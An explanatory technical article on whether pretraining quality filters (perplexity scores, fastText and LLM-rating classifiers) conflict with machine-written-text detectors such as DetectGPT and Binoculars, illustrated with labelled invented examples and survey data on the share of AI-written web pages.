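# Quality filters and machine-text filters in pretraining data: do they conflict?

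## Why would a pipeline filter for quality and against machine-written text?

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a large language model. In it, developers train the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus. Most of that text comes from the web, and most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of public web pages. A raw crawl contains a lot of spam, boilerplate and repetition, so developers pass it through a pipeline of filters. The quality filter keeps pages it scores as good training text. Some developers now add a machine-text filter, which removes pages that a language model wrote or substantially edited.

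Quality filters and machine-text filters are both meant to clean the corpus, but they may conflict. Many quality filters score predictable, polished prose highly, and many machine-text detectors count those traits as evidence that a machine wrote the text. If both respond to the same features, the detector may remove text that the quality filter would keep, including careful or plain prose written by people.

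### From crawl to corpus

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives document counts for each step of a pipeline. The developers started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, the last from the end of 2024. Software first stripped the HTML from each page and left the readable text. Simple rules then dropped pages from blocked addresses, very short or very long pages, and pages full of symbols or repetition. A small classifier identified the language of each page, and the developers kept the English ones. These steps removed 84.6% of the documents. Deduplication, which deletes exact and near copies, cut the remaining 38.8 billion to 9.7 billion, about 4% of the original total. A quality classifier scored documents only after deduplication. The developers used these scores and the topic of each page to decide which documents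 to drop and which to repeat. The final training mix drew on 3.15 billion web documents.

Other teams order the steps differently and set other thresholds. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline from the Chinese company Meituan that removed exact copies early, which cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. A blocklist of web addresses reduced this to 39.1 billion. The team's own rules then kept 34.2 billion, where the conventional rules would have kept 12.7 billion. A model that scored writing, coherence, completeness and safety cut the pool to 23.2 billion. Part of the difference between the two sets of rules comes from a test for the share of alphabetic characters on a page. The test is meant to catch garbled text, but it also removes mathematics that a developer may want to keep, because formulas contain few letters.

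### Perplexity, and the puzzle

Perplexity is a measure of how poorly a given language model predicts a text. The model, called the scoring model, assigns each token a probability p, given the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token) )

where the sum runs over all N tokens and the logarithm is the natural one. Take the sentence "The kettle is boiling", count each word as one token, and suppose that a scoring model gives the four words the probabilities 0.2, 0.01, 0.5 and 0.4. (These numbers are invented.) The four logarithms add up to about −7.8, their average is −1.96, and exp(1.96) is about 7.1. That corresponds to a guess among roughly seven equally likely words at each step. Now replace "boiling" with "sulking", to which the model gives a probability of only 0.0004. The perplexity rises to about 40.

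Both numbers depend on the scoring model as well as the sentence. Suppose the first model was trained on encyclopaedia articles and a second on children's stories, where kettles can have moods. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the second model gives the first three words the same probabilities as the first did.

| Sentence | Perplexity under the encyclopaedia model | Perplexity under the story model |
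|---|---|---|
| The kettle is boiling | 7.1 (last word: 0.4) | 11.9 (last word: 0.05) |
| The kettle is sulking | 39.8 (last word: 0.0004) | 10.0 (last word: 0.1) |

The two models rank the sentences in opposite order. To call a text "low-perplexity" therefore means little until one names the scoring model.

In *CCNet*, Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) used perplexity as a quality score. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia for each of 48 languages, computed the perplexity of Common Crawl pages under it, and split each language's pages into three equal parts. Journalism and other well-written prose fell in the low-perplexity third. Keyword lists had high perplexity, but so did some valid text, such as blog comments that read like speech. The team then trained word representations on each third and tested them on standard English analogy problems. Representations trained on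 the low-perplexity third scored 77.9, compared with 62.0 for the high-perplexity third. Results like these are why developers want a quality filter, although Wenzek and colleagues deleted nothing based on the score because they thought some of the high-perplexity text could be useful.

The simplest machine-text filter also uses perplexity, but in the opposite direction: it flags any text whose perplexity falls below some threshold. A language model produces text by choosing tokens to which it gives high probability, so its output tends to have low perplexity under a similar model. Human writers more often choose words to which such a model gives low probability.

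Suppose a pipeline measures perplexity with the encyclopaedia model. It keeps pages with a perplexity below 30 because they look well written, and removes those below 10 because they look machine-written. The quality filter discards the text about the sulking kettle and the machine-text filter discards the text about the boiling one, so only text with a perplexity between 10 and 30 gets through.

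In real pipelines, quality filters and detectors usually use different scoring models, and the kettle sentences show how much that can matter. Many current filters of both kinds are classifiers trained on labelled examples and do not compute perplexity. So the conflict is certain only in the toy version, and for actual filters it has to be measured.

### How much of the web is machine-written

Before 2023, a machine-text filter would have had little to remove. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, dated January 2019 to August 2026. They estimate that 23.6% of pages in the latest snapshot contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share grew by 0.2 percentage points a year until February 2023, by 4.6 points a year from then until January 2025, and by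 8.1 points a year after that. These rates imply a share of about 11% at the start of 2025, so more than half of the rise came after the newest snapshots used in *Olmo 3* and CuraWeb.

Visokay and colleagues estimate that 29.5% of pages on .com domains are machine-written, compared with 14.6% on .org and about 6% on .edu and .gov. They also sorted domains into six groups by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the other domains that link to a site. The share was 11.6% in the highest-ranked group, a few hundred domains such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% in the lowest-ranked group, which consists largely of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The two lowest-ranked groups hold 70.5% of pages and account for nearly four-fifths of the growth in machine-written text. The estimate is 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for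 pages with no English, but the detector performs much worse outside English.

Other teams report quite different numbers. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, an essay for the Pew Research Center, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English pages from a July 2026 snapshot of the same archive. Among pages in that snapshot dated after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the share was 35%, according to the essay's methodology. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, also report roughly 35%, for websites newly published by mid-2025. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing firm Graphite, gives the highest figure, about half of new English-language articles.

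| Source | What it counts | Language | Detection | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with at least 500 characters of main text, August 2026 | All | Two detectors, corrected for error | 23.6% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All sampled pages, July 2026 | English | One detector, uncorrected | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | Pages in the July 2026 sample dated after ChatGPT's release | English | One detector, uncorrected | 35% |
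| Dolezal and colleagues | Websites new to the Internet Archive, by mid-2025 | English | One detector, uncorrected | About 35% |
| Graphite | Articles published in early 2026 | English | Average of three detectors | 49.9% |

Much of the spread arises because some estimates cover every page in a snapshot and others cover only new pages. A snapshot contains many pages from before 2022 that no chatbot could have written, and these lower the overall share. The same difference also explains how Graphite can find a share that has stayed flat since early 2025 while Visokay and colleagues find one that is still climbing. Suppose that 10% of a snapshot is machine-written, and that over the next year new pages replace a fifth of it, half of them machine-written. The overall share rises to 18%, even though the share among new pages stays at 50%.

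The two 35% figures agree less closely than they seem to because they were measured differently. Dolezal and colleagues took the first archived copy of each website and judged it by its longest paragraph, month by month up to May 2025. The Pew figure combines pages published over nearly four years, but only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and those that do are unlikely to be typical of the rest.

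The gap between Pew's 10% and the 23.6% of Visokay and colleagues is harder to explain, because both figures describe the stock of pages in Common Crawl. The Pew sample is English, and the comparable estimate for English-only pages is even higher, at 32.8%. Page selection explains some of the gap. Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text and left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of it, whereas the Pew team ran the detector on the whole body text of every page.

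Error correction explains some more. The Pew team reported the share of pages that a detector called Open Pangram flagged. If a detector catches a fraction s of machine-written pages and wrongly flags a fraction f of human-written ones, the true share follows from the flagged share:

true share = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

With s = 0.7 and f = 0.03, again invented values, the true share is about 25% when a detector flags 20% of pages, because it misses more pages than it wrongly flags. Visokay and colleagues fitted a more elaborate version of this calculation. They ran Open Pangram, a trained classifier, on every page and added Binoculars, a perplexity-based detector, on pages with English. They estimated the false alarm rate from snapshots taken before 2022 and the miss rate from collections of known machine text.

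Even so, the two results do not quite agree. Visokay and colleagues calculate that Open Pangram would flag 13% to 19% of all English pages if they skipped the text extraction. Pew's 10% lies below that range, although they describe the range as bracketing it. The two teams also seem to have run the same detector at different levels of strictness. It flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT in the Pew study, but 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022 in the other.

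The 23.6% estimate also depends on an assumption. A detector may flag more pages because machine-written text has become more common or because the detector is making more mistakes, and the cause can't be determined from the flags alone. Visokay and colleagues assumed that the detectors' error rates changed once, after 2021. With that assumption, and with prevalence free to change over time, their estimate stayed between 22.3% and 24.2% however they varied the rest of the model. When they let the false alarm rate vary between snapshots in a small pilot, the final estimate ranged from 9% to 22%. The exact level is therefore uncertain, but the rise since 2022 is much better supported, since all of these teams find it with different samples, and Pew's uncorrected data show the same ordering of domains, with .com well above .org and .edu and .gov lowest.

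The stock figures are the relevant ones for a developer, because a pipeline takes in whole snapshots. A corpus that pools snapshots from the past decade will contain a smaller share of machine-written text than the latest crawl, but that share will be larger if the developer favors recent pages to keep the model's knowledge current.

There are reasons to keep machine-written text out of pretraining data. Dolezal and colleagues found that websites flagged as AI-generated or AI-assisted were more alike in content than other sites, with an average similarity score 33% higher, and that their average positive sentiment score was about double. They did not find significant evidence that factual errors rose or writing styles converged as machine-written text spread. They also raise the concern of model collapse, in which models degrade after training on the output of earlier models.

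These worries apply less to synthetic training data, which a developer generates on purpose. The developer picks the model and the prompt, can check the results, and decides how much to use and when. The *Olmo 3* team, for example, keeps structured material such as question-and-answer pairs out of the first stage of training, partly because there is often too little of it for that stage, even with synthetic generation, and partly because its outsized effect on test scores makes other data sources harder to compare. Machine-written text in a crawl has no reliable label, and the developer usually cannot tell which model wrote it, from what prompt, or whether anyone checked it. A pipeline can therefore use a detector to remove machine-written web pages and still add synthetic data, which needs no detector, without contradiction.

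## What does a quality filter reward?

A quality filter's score is always a proxy for how much a page will help a model, because no one can measure that directly for a single page. Some developers train a classifier to recognise pages that resemble chosen examples, or to predict the rating an LLM would give. Others use perplexity under a language model trained on Wikipedia, which is the only one of these scores that measures how predictable the text is.

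### Perplexity as closeness to Wikipedia

CCNet scores pages with a 5-gram model, an old kind of language model that takes little compute. It estimates the probability of each token from counts of what followed the same four tokens in Wikipedia, and uses shorter sequences when it has no count for all four. Its window is only five tokens, so it cannot detect whether one paragraph follows from another. A page gets a low perplexity when its short sequences of words are common in Wikipedia.

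Wenzek and colleagues describe the score as closeness to the target domain. Specialised forums with their own jargon and the chatty blog comments both landed in the high-perplexity third because their vocabulary is far from Wikipedia's. The scores are also hard to compare across languages. The English model had about 45 times as much training text as the Gujarati one, and the team set separate cut-offs for each language because it suspected that differences in perplexity came more from the size of each Wikipedia than from the quality of the pages.

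The team also trained BERT, an earlier type of language model that fills in missing words, once on Wikipedia and once on the low-perplexity third of the crawl. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the crawl version averaged 75.9% across four languages and the Wikipedia version 72.6%. In three of the languages, the crawl supplied more text, which may explain the difference. In English, the amounts were roughly equal, and the crawl version still scored higher, 85.0% to 82.8%. The crawl pages were selected for looking like Wikipedia but were better training data than Wikipedia, which suggests that resemblance to Wikipedia isn't what makes a page good.

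### Pruning studies and the lowest-perplexity text

Two studies from 2023 and 2024 found that the pages with the lowest perplexity were the worst ones to keep, so low perplexity does not mean high quality.

*When Less is More* (Marion, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used models of different sizes to score a sample of a 2022 Common Crawl snapshot by perplexity. It kept between 10% and 70% of the text, taken from the bottom, middle or top of the perplexity range, and trained a new model on each selection. Models trained on the middle of the range did best, while those trained on the lowest-perplexity text did worst, especially when a larger model had done the scoring. With the largest scoring model, a model trained on the middle half of the data was about 1% better at predicting held-out pages than one trained on all of it.

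Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, repeated the exercise with two corpora, the Pile and Dolma, and judged the results on 33 question-answering tests. Only 16% of the Pile, a mixture of 22 sources, is general web text, while 81% of Dolma is Common Crawl. A 125-million-parameter model computed the perplexities, and a billion-parameter model trained on the half that the researchers kept. In the table, 0 means random guessing and 100 means a perfect score.

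| Text kept | Average score, the Pile | Average score, Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 13.73 | 13.84 |
| Lowest-perplexity half | 9.56 | 12.96 |
| Middle half | 13.50 | 15.35 |
| Highest-perplexity half | 15.62 | 14.52 |

Part of the large drop on the Pile probably comes from its mixture of sources. Selecting the high-perplexity half cut the shares of GitHub code, arXiv papers and PubMed papers each to a third or less of their original size, so the low-perplexity half must have held most of that material. A model trained mostly on code and papers will do poorly on general questions. On Dolma, which is mostly web pages, keeping the low-perplexity half lowered the score by less than one point.

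CCNet used a different kind of scoring model, which may explain why these results seem to contradict it. Ankner and colleagues trained theirs on a random sample of the corpus it then scored. They point out that perplexity under a model trained on curated text estimates whether a page belongs with that text, while perplexity under a model trained on the corpus being scored is closer to a measure of difficulty. A page can be easy by this measure because it is repetitive or formulaic, even if it is unpolished.

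*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) tested the first kind of perplexity directly. DataComp-LM, or DCLM, is a benchmark for filters in which every model has the same training recipe and only the data changes. Li, Fang and colleagues scored pages with a small model trained on edited prose (Wikipedia, books and scientific papers) and kept the pages with low perplexity. Selecting for low perplexity raised the average over 22 tests from 27.5 to 29.0, on a scale where 0 is random guessing.

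One result from Marion and colleagues fits this account less well. When they scored pages with a model trained on Wikipedia, the best selection was still the middle 70%, although this model ranked pages more usefully than one trained on Common Crawl. But they judged each selection by how well the trained model predicted held-out pages from the same crawl, which penalises any filter that makes the training data less like the crawl. Ankner and colleagues show that this kind of measure can be misleading. On the Pile, their model trained on high-perplexity text had a worse perplexity on held-out text than the model trained on unfiltered data (8.51 compared with 7.83), but a better benchmark average. So Marion and colleagues' result may not carry over to benchmark scores.

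### A filter that only counts words

Running a neural network over an entire crawl is expensive. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, a paper that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, replace it with word counts. Their method has four steps:

1. Count how often each token occurs in the corpus (a sample is enough) and divide by the total, which gives the token's frequency.
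2. For each document, compute the mean of the logarithms of its tokens' frequencies, and the standard deviation of the frequencies.
3. Find the median of both numbers over the whole corpus.
4. Discard the documents furthest from either median, in both directions.

The reasoning is that ordinary prose has a fairly stable ratio of function words, such as "the" and "is", to content words. A list of product names has too few function words, and a page of line breaks just repeats one very common token.

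If "the" makes up 5% of all tokens, "is" 1%, and "kettle", "boiling" and "sulking" 0.001% each, then the mean log frequency of "The kettle is boiling" is about −7.7. "The kettle is sulking" and "Is boiling kettle the" get exactly the same score. A string of four words as rare as "kettle" gets −11.5. The filter can separate prose from a keyword list, but it doesn't measure whether a word is predictable in its context.

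It still gave the best average in the researchers' own comparison. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on half of a sample of Dolma and averaged 20 tests:

| Filter | Time to filter | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.78 |
| fastText classifier | 3.6 hours | 7.09 |
| Similarity to books and Wikipedia | 4 hours | 7.56 |
| Perplexity, both extremes removed | 216 GPU-hours | 8.22 |
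| Word frequency | 0.25 hours | 9.20 |

The models saw only about 6 billion tokens, so all of these scores are close to chance and the ranking may not hold at a realistic scale. The perplexity filter lowered the score on symbolic problems such as arithmetic from 13.22 without a filter to 7.91, probably because mathematics and code look unusual next to web prose and the filter removed much of them. The word-frequency filter lowered it less, to 11.13.

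This filter rewards text that is typical of the corpus, so whether it keeps a document depends on what else the corpus contains. When Seo and colleagues mixed Chinese text into English at a ratio of 1 to 100, the filter marked nearly all of the Chinese as noise. Once the Chinese text exceeded a fifth of the volume of the English, the filter removed about as much of it as chance would. The researchers consider this an advantage, arguing that a model cannot learn a language from a few pages. But the filter can also discard good writing because it is rare in the corpus.

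### Classifiers trained on chosen examples

To build a quality classifier, a developer labels one set of text as good, usually samples a second set at random from the crawl, and trains a model to tell them apart. The model then estimates the probability that each page in the crawl belongs to the good set, and the developer keeps the pages with the highest scores.

OpenAI used a filter of this kind for GPT-3, released in 2020, with Wikipedia, books and a collection of web pages as the good examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) note in *The Data-Quality Illusion* that the developers sampled pages at random with a strong bias towards high scores, which let some low-scoring pages through. Meta's LLaMA and Google's GLaM and PaLM later used classifiers that also relied on Wikipedia, along with books in Google's case. Like CCNet, all of these filters reward resemblance to edited human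 writing.

In DCLM, Li and colleagues changed the examples used to train the quality filter. They used fastText, a very simple classifier that represents a page by its words and pairs of adjacent words and ignores all other word order. They trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them good examples and half a random sample of crawled pages that had already passed basic rules. The good examples were highly rated posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and text from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers that developers use to train chatbots. Nait Saada and colleagues list GPT-4 as the source of OpenHermes, so some of the good examples were LLM output and the rest were written by people.

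The choice of examples had a larger effect than the choice of method. In the first table, models with 1.4 billion parameters trained on the output of different filters:

| Filter | Average over 22 tests |
|---|---|
| Basic rules only | 27.5 |
| Pages that other pages are likely to link to | 26.1 |
| Classifier on neural text embeddings | 27.2 |
| An LLM judges each page | 28.6 |
| Low perplexity under a model of edited text | 29.0 |
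| fastText with OpenHermes and Reddit examples | 30.2 |

The perplexity filter comes within 1.2 points of the best classifier. In the second table, every filter uses fastText, and only the good examples change. The models there are larger, at 7 billion parameters, and each was trained on the top-scoring 10% of pages.

| Good examples | Average over 22 tests | MMLU (exam questions) |
|---|---|---|
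| OpenHermes and Reddit explanations | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| GPT-3-style mixture | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| Web pages shared on Reddit | 34.7 | 25.0% |

Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, so the differences in the last column are mostly noise. The 3.5-point gap on the broader average is less likely to be noise, although Li and colleagues say they could not explore variation between training runs enough. A filter built to find explanations and answers beat filters built to find encyclopaedias, books and shared links, perhaps partly because the tests consist largely of questions. Stricter filtering also helped, with an average of 41.0 when keeping the top 10% and 38.7 when keeping the top 20%.

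IBM's *GneissWeb* (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) relies more on LLM output. It uses DCLM's classifier together with a second fastText classifier of its own, trained on 200,000 good examples and 200,000 bad ones. Of the good examples, 190,000 come from Cosmopedia, a set of textbooks, blog posts, stories and how-to articles that the open model Mixtral wrote. The other 10,000 are web pages that a larger version of Mixtral rated at least 4 out of 5 for educational quality. The bad examples are web pages that scored 2 or less.

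The recipe also includes a readability formula, which adds the number of words to the number of words with three letters or fewer and divides the total by the number of sentences. "The kettle is boiling" scores 6, and a single sentence of 30 words, 12 of them short, scores 42. The formula estimates how hard a text is for someone who reads English as a foreign language. The team treats a high score as a sign of low quality, so the filter favors short, plain sentences by design. Good pages on science, education, technology and medicine are often hard to read, so the team adjusted the filter to each page's topic.

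GneissWeb is much less strict than DCLM. It keeps about 10 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in its source, the FineWeb corpus, because the team wanted enough text for the long first stage of training. Small models trained on it scored 2.73 points higher than models trained on FineWeb across 11 benchmarks, and 1.75 points higher on an extended set of 20. Those gains are for the whole recipe, which also removes repeated passages, so they do not measure the effect of the LLM-written examples alone.

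### Classifiers trained on LLM ratings

A developer can also describe quality in a prompt and use an LLM to find the examples. FineWeb-Edu, from the AI company Hugging Face, is the best-known corpus built this way. Hugging Face used Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, to rate a sample of FineWeb pages for educational value. It then trained a small classifier to predict the rating, since running the large model over trillions of tokens would have cost too much. Keeping only pages with a predicted rating of at least 3 removed 92% of the tokens and left 1.3 trillion. Models trained on the remaining pages scored higher on tests of knowledge and lower on some others.

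That pattern fits the prompt, because a filter for educational value will favour pages that read like teaching material, and those help most with exam-style questions. The LLM did not write the pages, so the link to machine-written text is less direct than in GneissWeb. The filter instead reflects the LLM's ratings of human-written pages, including any bias towards a particular style.

Li and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model on FineWeb-Edu and another on their own corpus, DCLM, for 280 billion tokens each. The FineWeb-Edu model averaged 41.9 on the 22 tests and scored 37.3% on MMLU, a set of exam questions, compared with 48.9 and 50.8% for the DCLM model. The corpora differ in more than the classifier, because their developers also used different methods to extract text and remove duplicates. Still, FineWeb-Edu, which was selected for educational value, led to worse results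 on exam questions than DCLM, which was selected for resemblance to chatbot answers and forum posts.

Li and colleagues also compared filters with human judgements of quality and found that the judgements had only limited value for identifying good training data.

### Why the scores rise

Nait Saada and colleagues tested whether a classifier works by finding pages like the good examples. They trained a classifier for each of several reference sets that developers use as good examples, filtered a large web corpus to varying degrees, and trained models with 350 million parameters on what remained. Then they measured each model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, and how well it predicted the text of the reference set behind its filter.

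Accuracy generally rose as the filter became stricter, but prediction of the reference set mostly improved at first and then got worse. For two of the sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on the unfiltered corpus. The exception was the set of ARC-Easy questions, where both measures improved together.

The explanation starts from what a classifier computes. Let R(x) be the probability of a page x in the reference set and W(x) its probability in the web corpus. An ideal classifier trained on equal amounts of both gives the page the score

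score(x) = R(x) / (R(x) + W(x))

which rises with the ratio R(x)/W(x). A page therefore scores highly if it is common in the reference set and also if it is rare on the web. An invented example shows what follows from this.

| Type of page | Share of reference set | Share of web | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain explanation | 60% | 20% | 3 | 0.75 |
| Answer in numbered steps | 30% | 1% | 30 | 0.97 |
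| Anything else | 10% | 79% | 0.13 | 0.11 |

Plain explanations make up 60% of the reference set, but answers in numbered steps get the higher score because the web has so few of them. A developer who keeps the top 21% of the web gets both types and drops the rest, so the model should predict the reference set better than it would without the filter. A developer who keeps the top 1% gets only numbered steps, so the model is never trained on plain explanations and predicts them less well.

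In the terms of information theory, and for a model that learns its training data perfectly,

loss on the reference set = H(R) + KL(R ‖ F)

where F is the distribution of the filtered pages. H(R), the entropy of the reference set, is the same whatever the filter does. KL(R ‖ F), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the filtered pages become a worse match for the reference set. A rising loss under a strict filter therefore suggests that the filtered corpus has moved away from its supposed model. Real models do not learn perfectly, least of all small ones, so this reading is approximate.

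Nait Saada and colleagues checked the explanation by sorting one reference set, a collection of scientific blogs and papers, into ten groups by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, the loss fell steadily on the top-scoring group and rose sharply on the bottom one. The filter therefore in effect also selects within the reference set, keeping the part that looks least like the web, which is also closer to the benchmark. Continuing to train a larger model on the top tenth of this set improved its ARC-Easy score, but training on the whole set did not. The researchers also tried a method that samples web pages to match a reference set as a whole. With LLM-written answers as the reference set, this method produced better predictions of that set but lower benchmark accuracy than the classifier did.

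*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, the version of the study at the ICML 2026 conference, adds that training on filtered web pages can beat training on the reference set itself, even when that set is large enough. CCNet's English comparison with Wikipedia looks like an early case of the same effect. In both, much of the benefit may come from removing bad pages, whichever good examples the filter uses. But the DCLM comparison shows that the examples still matter, since four sets used with the same method gave averages from 34.7 to 41.0.

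A classifier will also use any difference between its good and bad examples, including differences unrelated to quality. The LLM-written answers in one reference set were shorter than typical web pages, and Nait Saada and colleagues found that the classifier gave short pages higher scores. The bias remained when they restricted the lengths of the good examples. It disappeared only when they chose web pages of matching length as the bad examples.

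Some of the positive examples used to train DCLM's classifier are GPT-4 output, while the negative examples come from crawls made before 2023, when such text was very rare on the web. Wording that is typical of GPT-4 and unusual in older web pages should therefore raise a page's score. This is an inference from how the classifier was trained, and confirming it would require scoring actual machine-written pages.

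### Which pipelines use which filter

Perplexity filters are still used mainly in corpora derived from CCNet. Emami Gohari and colleagues list CC100, a multilingual corpus, and RedPajama, an open imitation of LLaMA's training data. Marion and colleagues also cite ROOTS, another multilingual corpus, whose developers removed pages with high perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia.

| Corpus or model | Quality filter | Standard of quality |
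|---|---|---|
| CC100, ROOTS | Perplexity | Wikipedia |
| RedPajama | Perplexity and a classifier | Wikipedia and the pages it cites |
| GPT-3 | Classifier | Wikipedia, books, selected web pages |
| GLaM, PaLM | Classifier | Wikipedia and books |
| DCLM | Classifier | GPT-4 answers and Reddit explanations |
| FineWeb-Edu | Classifier | LLM ratings of educational value |
| GneissWeb | Two classifiers, readability and other rules | DCLM's examples, LLM-written texts, LLM ratings |

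The second version of RedPajama supplies perplexity and other scores as labels but does no filtering, so anyone who builds on it can decide whether to use the scores. Among the newer corpora, Nemotron-CC, Zyda-2, *Olmo 3* and CuraWeb select pages with trained quality models. Companies with leading commercial models publish little about their data, so some may still use perplexity.

The argument that quality filters and machine-text filters conflict because both measure perplexity therefore applies to CC100, ROOTS and related corpora. For most recent open corpora, whether the filters conflict depends on whether the machine-text detector responds to the features that distinguish the quality classifier's examples of good text from the rest of the web. In DCLM and GneissWeb, those examples include LLM-written text.

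## Does a machine-text filter use the same features as a quality filter?

Whether the two filters use the same features depends on the machine-text detector. The simplest detectors flag text with low perplexity, which CCNet treats as a sign of a well-written page, so they conflict with a perplexity-based quality filter. Later detectors compare a text's perplexity with a baseline, which should remove much of the conflict. Supervised detectors learn from examples of human and machine writing, so the features they use depend on how their developers chose the examples.

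No published study seems to have compared quality scores with detector scores on the same web pages, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from how detectors work, which features separate human from machine text, and where detectors make mistakes.

### Likelihood thresholds

A likelihood detector flags text with low perplexity, which is equivalent to a high average log probability per token. According to *DetectGPT* (2023), which proposed an alternative, this method was the most common way at the time to detect machine text without training a classifier.

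Suppose a pipeline uses one scoring model for both filters. The quality filter keeps texts with a perplexity below 60, and the machine-text filter removes those below 18. The four texts and all the numbers are invented.

| Text | Perplexity | Quality filter | Likelihood detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM article | 12 | Keeps | Removes |
| Careful encyclopaedia entry | 15 | Keeps | Removes |
| Non-native essay | 20 | Keeps | Keeps |
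| Dialect forum post | 90 | Removes | Keeps |

Of the three human texts, only the essay passes both filters. The machine-text filter removes the encyclopaedia entry, even though it has the highest quality score of the three, and the quality filter removes the forum post because its score is too low.

Likelihood thresholds are also poor detectors, for reasons unrelated to quality. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call one of these the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The result had a log perplexity of 2.20 under Falcon, an open language model, which was well above the average for both human and machine text. Given the prompt, the words "capybara" and "astrophysics" are easy to predict, but a detector doesn't see the prompt, so a likelihood threshold would take the text for human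 writing. (A log perplexity of 2.20 is a perplexity of about 9, lower than any in the invented table. A cut-off chosen for one scoring model is useless for another.)

Another problem is that stock phrases raise a text's average probability but are weak evidence of who wrote it, because both people and LLMs use them often. *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a human-written sentence that begins "We propose an efficient framework". The paper compares human news articles with continuations by a Llama model, based on how highly a smaller model, GPT-J, ranked each token among its predictions. The gap between human and machine text in the logarithm of the rank was 1.59 among low-probability tokens and 0.45 among high-probability tokens.

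Guo and colleagues therefore built a detector that uses only the least predictable tokens in each text, about 15% of all tokens in this test. CCNet averages predictability over every token. Two pages can have the same average but differ in their least predictable words, so even two filters based on token probabilities may disagree about which pages look alike.

### Probability curvature

DetectGPT compares a passage with slightly altered versions of itself. It works in three steps:

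1. A separate model, such as Google's T5, makes many small rewrites of the passage.
2. A scoring model computes the log probability of the original and of each rewrite.
3. The detector subtracts the average for the rewrites from the figure for the original:

curvature(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(rewrite of x)

Machine-written passages tend to lie near a local maximum of the probability a language model assigns to text, so almost any small change makes them less likely. This is less true of human passages. In tests on machine-written news, *DetectGPT* beat the strongest earlier method of its kind by more than 0.1 in AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random machine text above a random human one (0.5 is chance).

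The subtraction removes the overall level of predictability, which is what a perplexity-based quality filter measures. In the invented example, the LLM article has an average log probability of −2.48 per token and the encyclopaedia entry has −2.71. Suppose rewriting lowers the article's average to −2.80 and the entry's to −2.75. The curvature per token is then 0.32 for the article and 0.04 for the entry. The two texts are almost equally predictable, but only the article was close to the model's most probable wording.

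*Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) saves computation by not producing and scoring whole rewrites. At each position, it compares the actual token with alternatives a model might have put there, given the same preceding words. Suppose the model gives "boiling" a probability of 0.5 after "The kettle is", "hot" 0.3 and "empty" 0.2. The average log probability of a random draw is −1.03. "Boiling" has a log probability of −0.69, which is 0.34 above that average, and "empty" has −1.61, which is 0.58 below it. A text scores highly if its author chose the more likely words more consistently than random draws from the model would.

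Guo and colleagues computed a normalised version of this score for 5,400 pairs of human and machine texts from 12 models. The machine texts averaged 1.43 and the human texts averaged close to zero. A score that separates authorship from predictability should produce this result, but we can't tell from these averages whether polished human texts score higher than casual ones.

### The Binoculars ratio

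Binoculars, the detector that Hans and colleagues proposed, gets its baseline from a second language model. Let q be the scoring model and p a closely related model. For a text of L tokens,

log perplexity = −(1/L) × Σᵢ log q(tokenᵢ)

log cross-perplexity = −(1/L) × Σᵢ Σᵥ p(v) × log q(v)

Binoculars score = log perplexity / log cross-perplexity

where i runs over the positions in the text and v over every token that could come next, with both models seeing the same earlier tokens. The log perplexity depends on what the author wrote at each position. The log cross-perplexity depends on what the second model would have expected there. If the subject is odd, both numbers rise, and the ratio changes much less. Hans and colleagues used Falcon-7B-Instruct as q and Falcon-7B as p, and set the cut-off at 0.901. The capybara text scored 0.73, so its log cross-perplexity must have been about 3.0, and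 the detector correctly flagged it.

The next table applies the ratio to the four invented texts, with invented cross-perplexities and a cut-off of 0.90.

| Text | Log perplexity | Log cross-perplexity | Ratio | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM article | 2.48 | 2.95 | 0.84 | Removes |
| Careful encyclopaedia entry | 2.71 | 2.90 | 0.93 | Keeps |
| Non-native essay | 3.00 | 3.20 | 0.94 | Keeps |
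| Dialect forum post | 4.50 | 4.40 | 1.02 | Keeps |

The detector removes only the LLM article. The encyclopaedia entry and the essay now get through the whole pipeline, and only the quality filter removes the forum post. So a document with low perplexity can score well on quality without triggering the detector, as long as its baseline is low too. Whether careful human prose has such a low baseline is an empirical question.

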